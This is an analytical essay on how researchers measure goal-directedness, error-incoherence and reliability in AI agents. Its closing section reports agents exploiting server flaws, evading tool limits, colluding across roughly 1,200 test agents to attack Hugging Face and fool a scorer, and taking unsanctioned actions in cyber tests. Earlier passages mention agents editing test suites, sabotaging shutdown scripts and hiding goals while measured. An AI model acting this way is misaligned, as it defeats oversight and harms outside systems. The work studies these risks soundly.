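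The simulation matters because small failures multiply over a long task even when an agent always does its best. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested current models on command-line tasks made of successive segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached, but only 47% of its runs passed all six. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the figures were 74% and 16%. A model with an independent 88% chance of passing each segment would pass all six about 46% of the time, so the gap between 88% and 47% does not by itself show that Sonnet slackens on long tasks.

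### Towers, random moves and passages from Wikipedia

The other three tasks also involve blocks. In the first, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible, which means thinking through the possible combinations. The researchers test separately whether it can list the combinations, work out their heights and pick the best. The second task also requires it to build the towers. The environment perturbs the model's work by replacing one action in five with a random one, and it inserts irrelevant Wikipedia passages into a fifth of its status updates. The third task combines all of this with the noisy measurements.

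Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with thirty runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, reports both above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%.

Models often fell short because they took too few measurements. Every model measured blocks less often when the heights were only a step toward building something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably measure them several times, and went ahead without doing so. The resulting towers were not the best possible.

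Models' goal-directedness was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than their ordinary task scores would suggest. No model built the towers perfectly when the environment interfered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as expected from their separate skills, so they scored very high on goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost flawless at building specified towers when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the others on the larger task because they used less of their ability. The ranking of models by goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that Everitt and colleagues were measuring a fairly stable trait.

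Another test came closer to measuring convergence under perturbation. A model had to stack fifteen blocks, but the tower collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models that built highest were mostly those that made fuller use of their abilities on the main tasks, but the three Gemini models, out of eight tested, didn't fit this pattern. Models that use their abilities more fully may also persist more after a setback, but this evidence is thin.

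Changing the prompt gives better evidence that effort can vary while ability stays fixed. The researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in some runs and told it that its answer didn't matter in others. It built taller towers in the first case and shorter ones in the second. Even with encouragement, its towers were well below the height predicted from its measuring skill. A developer could therefore improve an agent's scores somewhat by changing a line of its prompt.

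### Unused ability or trouble combining skills

A model that can do every part of a task may still be unable to put the parts together, and the formula would count this as a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues read the logs to check for this problem and found that models nearly always had the right general approach, though on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. To test whether the models were losing track in a long conversation, they also gave the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time without clearing the earlier text. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length wasn't the whole explanation, although it did seem to hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash.

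Other research gives more reason to take the objection seriously. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested questions in which the answer to one step feeds into the next. The largest Llama 3 model failed 39% of the questions whose steps it could answer separately, and the smallest failed 72%. The questions are short and have a single answer, which leaves little room for low effort, so much of the gap is probably due to inability. But o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, failed only 18%, compared with 49% for a non-reasoning model of the same generation. One could describe that improvement as a new ability or as fuller use of an existing one.

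In practical work, too, agents often complete parts of a task but not the whole. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that agents which make most of their tool calls correctly often fail the complete task. At the largest workload in the business tasks of *SkillHorizon* (2026), Grok achieved 73.4% of the separate goals but finished only 52.4% of the tasks. Much of this gap could arise because a task requires every part to succeed, so the chances of success on each part multiply. That explanation fits less well with *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), where success held up or declined gently as researchers combined the first few subtasks, then dropped sharply. Something about the larger task made the parts harder, but we can't tell from the drop whether the agents had reached a limit or stopped trying. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of realistic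 office and software work, suggests that models may fail partly because they finish early, without exploring their environment enough. That looks more like unused ability, provided the agent could tell there was more to find.

Everitt and colleagues also have to assume that a model tries its hardest on the subtasks. If it is careless there too, the prediction will be too low and the model will seem more goal-directed than it is. They also measure effort only toward the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short and finish promptly might take one measurement per block because it is pursuing brevity effectively, and its low score would then indicate a competing goal.

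Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. It would be hard to learn much from the same tasks because, as the forum post points out, models were already scoring above 95% in early 2025, which left almost no room for improvement. The original experiment excluded reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies in trials. A useful repetition would need harder tasks that still divide neatly into subtasks, but most real work doesn't divide that way.

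### An agent's picture of the maze

An agent can also miss its target because it has a wrong picture of its surroundings, even if its actions make sense given that picture. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues looked for such cases by examining both an agent's moves and its model's internal activity.

Their agent used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, to move through mazes drawn in text. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from empty rooms to dense networks of walls. The agent could see the whole maze, so a standard search algorithm could find the best moves for comparison. The researchers avoided partly hidden mazes because even leading models tended to retrace their steps in them, which made it hard to tell whether the models lacked ability or weren't pursuing the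 goal.

Every move the agent made in empty rooms was optimal, compared with only 66.6% in the densest mazes. The researchers then reflected, rotated and transposed the mazes, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes kept the difficulty the same and had no statistically significant effect on the agent's performance. The agent was evidently responding to the goal's position rather than following a habit such as drifting toward the upper right. This is decent evidence that it converges on the goal from varied starting points, but little evidence of how it handles disturbances, since the maze never changed after the agent set off.

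Other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves led toward the key. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, so its success rate gave almost no sign of its attraction to the key.

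In a third maze, one of two equally short routes passed through a useless key, and the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without the key, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth having. An evaluator who scored only whether the agent reached the goal would have missed this second target.

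To study how the model represented the maze, the researchers trained small classifiers called probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activations. The best probe correctly identified about 70% of squares as wall, open space, agent or goal. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even in the largest mazes, but it was poor at locating walls. On the 11 by 11 mazes, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe.

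The researchers then checked the agent's moves against the map they had decoded, and on average 82.5% made sense on it. Among moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded map. The researchers attribute many of these failures to a blurred map rather than to a lack of goal-directedness. This is a reasonable reading, but some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance, because one or two of the four possible moves usually lead toward any given square.

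The agent's moves also fit the real maze slightly better than the decoded map, with about 87% fitting the real maze when averaged over maze sizes. If the probe had captured what the agent believed, the decoded map should have fit better. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent has only a rough idea of where things are, and that their decoding loses this uncertainty by choosing a single square for the agent and another for the goal. When they accepted moves that suited any of several likely positions, the decoded maps did better than the real maze, but this improvement is hard to interpret because the test was more lenient.

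Other probes tested for plans. A probe could predict the next action 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned about its move, compared with 41.5% before it reasoned and 25% for a random guess. Probes predicted five actions in a row at most 7.3% of the time, using activations recorded before reasoning. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because a route through a maze often continues in one direction. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterward. The model seems to begin with a rough map and a loose plan, then concentrate on the next step.

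The team tried to show that the agent uses these representations by replacing its activations with ones from a maze in which the agent or goal stood elsewhere. The agent's actions changed only when the team replaced activations in every layer at once. Replacing them in single layers, at the places where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The agent's behaviour and internals are broadly consistent with each other, but it remains unproven that the decoded map guides its moves.

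### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Both of these studies respond to an earlier measure based on prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number by calculating how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume it pursues a certain goal than if we assume it acts at random.

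Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If an observer assumes random movement, each action has a probability of 0.5, whose natural logarithm is −0.69. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that it wants cheese, but imperfectly pursues it, can predict each move toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability is then

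0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50,

and the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that finds the cheese 95% of the time scores 0.49, and one that never misses scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because such consistent avoidance is equally unlikely to be an accident.

For longer tasks, the observer needs a model of how an imperfect agent would behave. For each possible level of success, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the agent's competence. They then keep the level that best predicts the agent's actual behaviour.

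In a small simulated world with a cliff and a gusty wind, an agent's goal-directedness score fell toward zero as researchers mixed more random moves into its behaviour. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still acted optimally. Many ways of behaving succeed when a task is easy, so success on an easy task is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal.

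The measure doesn't separate goal pursuit from ability, as Everitt and colleagues pointed out. A mouse that badly wants the cheese but has a blocked nose might guess wrong one time in five and score 0.19. A mouse that smells the cheese perfectly but loses interest one time in five would get the same score. The ability-adjusted formula would separate the two mice if someone could first test how well each can smell.

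The measure also depends on which situations the observer sees. On ordinary nights, the sales script would look perfectly goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers only behaviour in the situations observed, and suggest that later work could look at how behaviour changes under interventions. A measure based on prediction therefore needs perturbations as much as the reliability metrics do.

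One of their theorems shows that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate state, it must appear at least as goal-directed toward that state as toward the outcome. If a goal takes a month to reach, the agent's behaviour tomorrow will already contain some signs of it. But an evaluator can't tell from this evidence whether tomorrow's state is the agent's final goal or a means to something later.

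Choosing which goal to test for is a problem throughout this work. A fixed script counts as perfectly goal-directed if performing the actions it performs is allowed as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the measure can also be misleadingly low if researchers leave the system's real goal out of those they test. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that judgments of goal-directedness show only how well an observer's chosen model fits a system.

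### Adaptability and benchmark scores

The weak claim needs evidence that agents with higher benchmark scores also persist and adapt better. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues come closest to testing this directly in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (presented at NeurIPS 2025). They suggest that long tasks depend on simpler "precursor" capabilities such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They built small, automatically generated tests of these capabilities and compared models' results with the same models' scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems.

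An adaptability test inspired by developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test that takes about ten steps strongly predicted results on many tests that take hundreds. Adaptability is arguably closer to convergence under perturbation than persistence is.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *PACE* (2026) argues that SWE-bench scores should in principle be predictable from cheaper, non-agentic tests, since both draw on skills such as planning, writing code and checking it. Suppose general ability has a correlation of 0.97 with both SWE-bench and the adaptability test. The two would then have a correlation of 0.94 with each other even if adaptability had no separate effect on SWE-bench scores. The observed correlation of 0.95 would then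 imply a correlation of only about 0.15 among models of equal general ability.

To support the weak claim, a study would have to compare models that do equally well on ordinary knowledge and coding tests but differ in adaptability, then check whether the more adaptable ones finish more long tasks. The study would also need many models. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their method predicted SWE-bench scores correctly but with large error bars.

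Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* describes a similar but less successful project. It used tests of simpler component abilities to try to predict results on tests of scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers' intentions. The component tests had low to medium predictive power. The easy versions helped somewhat, but the hard ones were useless or even misleading. Scheming is very different from software repair, but the result is a reason not to assume that a plausible component of a behaviour will predict it.

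### More ability or fuller use of it

In the ability-adjusted formula, an agent's score on a task where random actions achieve nothing is its goal-directedness multiplied by the score it could reach with full use of its abilities. A rise in success rate from 30% to 45% could therefore come from a change in the agent's abilities, its goal-directedness, or both.

| | Success rate with full use of ability | Goal-directedness | Actual success rate |
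|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 60% | 0.50 | 30% |
| New agent, more able | 90% | 0.50 | 45% |
| New agent, fuller use of ability | 60% | 0.75 | 45% |
| New agent, some of both | 75% | 0.60 | 45% |
| New agent, much more able but less goal-directed | 100% | 0.45 | 45% |

Time horizons and pass^k reflect only the right-hand column. On this definition the strong claim is false. GPT-4o is a counterexample, because it built towers about as well as models that had weaker skills but used them much more fully. The weak claim could still be true if developers tend to increase ability and its use together. The two most goal-directed of the eight models were also the newest, which fits this, but across all eight, Everitt and colleagues found no strong relation between how capable the models were and how fully they used their abilities.

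If the figures above 95% also applied to longer work, greater goal-directedness in this sense could explain little of the recent progress. A model that already uses 95% of its ability can improve its score by only about 5% by trying harder, so nearly all of the growth in time horizons since early 2025 would have come from greater ability. But a model has few reasons to give up on a tower of five blocks, whereas the agents in *The Tool Decathlon* may have been stopping early on harder work. Trying harder could improve scores much more on such tasks.

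The ability-adjusted measure has a limitation too: it can miss a lack of convergence under perturbation. The sales script shows almost no such convergence, but it would score 1, even after someone renamed the column, because it always does as well as it can. The agent with five bad patches might also score close to 1. Convergence, in turn, can improve with ability alone. An agent that learns enough about sales tax to get past its failed patches converges better even if it tries no harder than before.

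Evaluators could combine the two approaches by testing recovery both alone and within a long task. They might first ask an agent only to find a file that somebody has moved, and then move the same file while the agent is halfway through a repair. Suppose the agent finds the file 90% of the time in the first test but only 60% in the second. The first figure measures its ability to handle this disturbance, and the ratio of the two rates, 0.67, measures how much of that ability it uses when the disturbance blocks its progress toward another target. If a new version of the agent recovered in 80% of the long tasks, repeating both tests would show how much of the improvement came from being better at finding files and how much from being more inclined to look.

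## Whether errors become random or systematic as reliability rises

Even a very reliable agent sometimes fails, either by making the same mistake on every run or by going wrong in a different way each time. An agent that competently pursues the wrong target would likely fail in the same way each time, so varied failures suggest that the agent isn't steering toward a single outcome. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve and tasks get longer.

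### Squared bias plus variance

Their method splits error into a consistent part and a variable part. Suppose an agent estimates many times how long a repair will take. Its estimates average 0.2 hours too high, and they scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.4 hours. The bias is 0.2, and the variance is 0.4 squared:

error = bias² + variance = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

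error-incoherence = variance / error = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8.

Now suppose the agent makes sixteen independent estimates and reports their average. Averaging divides the variance by sixteen, to 0.01, but doesn't change the bias, because all sixteen estimates share it. The error falls to 0.05 and the error-incoherence to 0.2, so most of the remaining error is systematic.

The same split works for tasks that an agent either passes or fails. If the agent passes a task with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the error is their sum, 1 − p. Error-incoherence on that task is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the success rate.

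For a set of tasks, the result is the average variance divided by the average error, so it depends on how the failures are spread across the tasks.

| Success rates | Average success | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 95% on every task | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
| About 99% on 96% of tasks, 0% on the rest | 95% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
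| 100% on 95% of tasks, 0% on the rest | 95% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who raises an agent's success rate from 80% to 95% could end up with failures that are almost entirely random or entirely systematic. Evaluators who publish both success rates and outcome consistency already provide enough information to tell which, because outcome consistency on pass/fail tasks equals 1 minus four times the variance in outcomes.

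Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, argues that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but make no meaningful effort to control how much of it is random and how much systematic. That may be true of training, but judging agents by pass^k favours systematic failures over random ones. An agent that passes every task 95% of the time has a pass^20 of only 36%, while one that always passes 95% of tasks and never passes the others has a pass^20 of 95%.

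### Longer runs and larger models

The study grew out of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), in which Sohl-Dickstein questioned the assumption that more intelligent systems pursue their goals more single-mindedly. A small group of scientists ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models. Some ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot.

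Hägele and colleagues used measurements instead of these opinions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it wants to survive. They collected at least 30 samples for each question or software problem.

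In every setting, the models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy, so success rates alone can't explain the difference.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* attributes the scatter to the questions instead. A short argument may make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long one can support several, so the scatter would be weak evidence about the models. This objection is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, but it fits software repairs less well, because an agent's early actions there change what it has to deal with later.

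In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of professional work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. Scores varied most on complex tasks that used several applications, because an early difference could send the agent down a quite different path. Such growth in early differences is some evidence that the agent corrects its course only weakly.

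When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, most models' errors became slightly more consistent. The researchers suspect larger budgets improve backtracking and error correction. The effect was much smaller than the difference in consistency between naturally short and long attempts.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent ones on the hardest. Larger versions of Google's open Gemma 3 models also made less consistent errors on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but larger versions of Meta's Llama 3 did not.

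In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. Each model then made 2,048 moves on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models finished closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence rose. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

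This experiment comes close to testing convergence under perturbation, because the starting points vary and the model has to continue from wherever each mistake leaves it. The larger models converged better by this standard, since both their systematic and random errors shrank. Error-incoherence rose only because systematic error shrank faster, so a rising share of random error is compatible with rising goal-directedness.

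The researchers also averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, as in the repair example, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is harder when an agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

### What error-incoherence leaves out

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found a problem with the evidence on model size. Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic version of the split for multiple-choice questions. When a model's most common answer is correct, this version attributes nearly all of the model's error to variance, however rarely it gives another answer. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented results for a question with one correct answer and two wrong ones.

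| How the model's nine answers are spread | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four correct, three on one wrong answer and two on the other | 0.997 |
| Three on each of the possible answers | 0.940 |
| One correct, eight on the same wrong answer | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores as more incoherent than one that picks answers at random. Over a set of questions, the incoherence score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a weak model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are wrong and 20 differ from its usual answer. It scores 0.4. A stronger model with 12 wrong answers and 10 that differ from its usual answer scores 0.83, even though it departs from its usual answer half as often.

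Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two attempts at a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. But error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The larger models evidently answered more consistently overall, and their errors looked more random mainly because they made far fewer consistent mistakes.

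RobertM, a forum user, had raised a similar objection in February 2026 in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, yet it hardly ever fails. RobertM saw no reason to rule out that such a model would pursue goals against people's interests. By the same measure, a rock and a broken model that always gives the same answer both count as highly coherent.

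Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model but said the measure is undefined for a rock, which has no training objective. Sohl-Dickstein thought high error-incoherence would be good news in the nearly perfect model, because any goal it pursued that it wasn't trained for would be unlikely to stay the same from one run to the next. This is a fair point about the model's failures, but the measure doesn't cover its successes, and an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time could be extremely goal-directed in its successful runs.

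RobertM also objected that bias can come from inability as well as from a wrong goal. In the experiment with the bowl-shaped surface, the smallest models got stuck because they couldn't follow the right path, and nothing suggests they were pursuing a different goal. In the billing bug example, an agent that always fails because it doesn't understand sales tax has an error-incoherence of zero, and so does one that always edits the test suite to make its bad patch pass. Telling them apart requires a separate test of ability or examining what the agents did.

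A deceptive agent is harder to classify. Sohl-Dickstein expects it to show up as bias, since it would consistently cause an outcome its developers don't want. RobertM, replying to another commenter, said that such an agent could look friendly for as long as people were measuring it. RobertM's point is stronger, because if the agent behaves well throughout a test, its hidden goal produces no errors to divide into bias and variance.

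Another of the paper's authors accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, distinguishing it from how many errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single run fit together. The team has since changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the paper, and reworded the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" in the accompanying blog post to say that scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent. The revised post still presents the results as evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of goals that nobody trained the models to pursue.

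As the OSWorld results suggested, an agent that reads a vague request differently each time may still pursue its chosen outcome competently on every run. High error-incoherence can therefore mean that an agent pursues no goal or that it pursues a different one each time. Checking whether the errors within each run are consistent with a single goal helps distinguish these cases.

Graham and colleagues name ambiguity as one cause of variation. In their example, models often sabotaged a script that would shut them down, but largely stopped once the prompt made clear that accepting shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Another cause they give is indifference, since a model with no preference between its options may pick differently each time. One commenter on RobertM's post noted that variation can also be the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a good player is deliberately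 unpredictable.

A later forum post suggested separating three kinds of failure that the paper's measure combines:

- The agent had the information it needed but lost track of it during a long run. The post suggests repeating that information just before the critical decision to see whether the agent then acts correctly.
- The agent never looked for the information, although one question or tool call would have supplied it. Prompting the agent to investigate first should fix this.
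- The agent had the information, took it into account and still acted badly, because its values were wrong for that situation. Neither of the other remedies would help.

The post's author expects lost information to explain most of the scatter on long tasks, but presents no data. The classification is still useful because it suggests experiments and divides errors differently than bias and variance do. For example, an agent that never checks for a backup before deleting a database will fail the same way every time. An analyst would count that as bias even if the agent's goal was what the user wanted.

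### Newer models

The newest models in Hägele and colleagues' study date from 2025. More recent work suggests the opposite conclusion about whether better models fail more randomly, though it uses different measures.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four agents ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching through several documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate at 81.5%, and 61% of its errors were consistent, meaning it usually got the question wrong and followed at most two different sequences of actions across runs. Llama 3.1 70B was right 73.7% of the time, and only 25% of its errors were consistent. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points for any agent, because an early wrong step often led an agent to the same wrong answer.

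On the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were actually correct, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". The runs were only around five steps long, so the results don't contradict the finding that errors vary more on long runs. But they suggest that a more reliable agent can have more systematic failures.

Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, without tools. They asked each of 175 questions twenty times and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. They chose clear questions with high stakes or obviously desirable answers, so that ambiguity or indifference would not explain contradictions. One question was whether it is fine to drive after four beers. The models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means a model never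 contradicted itself. GPT-4.1 averaged about 2.4 after the team trained it on examples of insecure code from an earlier study.

These results make it less likely that leading models are generally incoherent, but a model can have stable opinions and still fail to stay on task over a hundred actions. Stability on one task also doesn't imply a common purpose across tasks. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that consistency across different tasks did not correlate with accuracy, although earlier work had found that consistency across repeated runs of the same task did.

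### More reliable agents with more scattered failures

Time horizons have grown because newer agents fail less often on tasks of any given length. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that failures become more random as runs get longer.

| Agent and task | Squared bias | Variance | Failure rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, one-hour tasks | 0.07 | 0.03 | 10% | 0.3 |
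| Old agent, eight-hour tasks | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.4 |
| New agent, one-hour tasks | 0.014 | 0.006 | 2% | 0.3 |
| New agent, eight-hour tasks | 0.06 | 0.04 | 10% | 0.4 |

The new agent fails a fifth as often as the old one at both task lengths, and its failures are no more scattered on the same work. Both agents' failures are more scattered on the longer tasks. A company that used the old agent for one-hour tasks might give the new one eight-hour tasks. It would see the same 10% failure rate, but the failures would be more scattered. The company could easily conclude that newer agents are more erratic, when the difference comes from the longer tasks.

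An agent whose failures are more scattered isn't necessarily less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. If one agent had ten times the ability of another but applied half as large a share of it coherently, it would be five times as effective.

### Lower variance and goal-directedness

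An agent's variance can fall without the agent becoming more goal-directed. Averaging sixteen estimates reduces variance but doesn't make the agent better at responding to a setback, and a fixed script has no variance as long as nothing changes. Variance can also fall because an agent has become better at correcting its course, but an evaluator can't tell these cases apart by rerunning an unchanged task.

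Changing the task in some runs shows the difference. Suppose an evaluator renames a column in the sales file in half the runs. The script succeeds whenever the column has its old name and fails whenever it doesn't. A somewhat erratic agent succeeds 70% of the time in either case. The total variance is the average variance within each condition plus the variance between the two conditions' success rates.

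| | Success, old name | Success, new name | Variance within conditions | Variance between conditions | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Erratic agent | 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.7 |

The agent has higher error-incoherence than the script, yet only the agent can handle the renamed column. Its lack of variance between conditions indicates convergence, provided that it also reaches the target reasonably often, since an agent that always fails has no variance between conditions either. If a new version succeeded 90% of the time in both conditions, it would converge better than the old one, but the evidence would come from the runs with the renamed column.

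This approach also works for targets that nobody intended, if the evaluator records which outcome the agent reached as well as whether it was correct. If the billing agent ends nearly every run by editing the test suite, even when the evaluator moves files, breaks tools and rewords the request, it is converging on passing the tests.

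## What rising reliability tells a risk assessor

An agent that corrects its course well will look for a way around an accidental obstacle, such as a moved file. A risk assessor needs to know whether it does the same when the obstacle is a permission that somebody may have revoked on purpose. Fault-injection tests provide little evidence about this because most of their faults are technical. Better evidence comes from reports that AI companies and outside investigators published in 2026, after agents had got past restrictions during tests and internal use.

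### Restrictions as obstacles

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and evaded the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

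Reaching the gated data and evading the tool's limits are fairly clear examples of an agent treating a restriction like a broken tool. Submitting a form it should have left alone is a weaker example, because the agent may have met no obstacle and only misjudged where its task ended.

In a much more serious case in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

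Many of these agents had an impossible task. The instructions allowed only one way of breaking into each target, and the benchmark's developers estimate that it cannot work for 30% to 40% of the targets. The agents soon found other ways to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not implemented this check, but the agents spent days looking for a general way to fool the scorer.

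METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's earlier account, which The Decoder reported in July, was that the agents wanted to steal solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answer key better would not stop an agent that wants to study the scorer.

The agents tried several ways to get a passing score and switched when one failed, so their behaviour had most of the features of convergence under perturbation. But METR saw no sign that they had found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when the period it studied ended. Their persistence was the dangerous part, but like the billing agent's five bad patches, it would not have raised a time horizon or pass^k score.

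Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs so that others could learn from the results, which a desire to pass their own tasks doesn't explain. METR attributes the agents' participation partly to a general inclination to help their peers, and one researcher noted that their training had sometimes included collaboration. The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Testing agents one at a time could miss a target that they adopt only in a group.

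The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, so ignorance of the rules is not a good explanation. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part.

### Rates and rival explanations

A case report can show that a behaviour is possible, but developers tend to publish the cases they happened to notice and thought serious. Anthropic presents its case studies of misbehaving agents as a starting point for measurement. Once developers have seen an agent alter records or hide a code change, they can design tests that count such failures.

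Some incidents are reported with a denominator, such as the total number of runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and describes how widely Anthropic searched for more.

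| Evidence | Cases | Searched or tested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents active on the message board when the Hugging Face attack began | Over 90% joined | 533 agents | Over 90% |
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 runs | 43 runs | 21% |
| Anthropic's initial scan | 3 incidents | About 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider scan | 4 incidents | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

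None of these figures measures how often agents break rules in ordinary work. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's public models. With only 43 runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. The wider scan has the opposite problem, since most of its transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. The initial scan also missed one of the four incidents. An assessor would ideally count only runs in which an agent had both a reason and an opportunity to get past a restriction, but these are much harder to identify.

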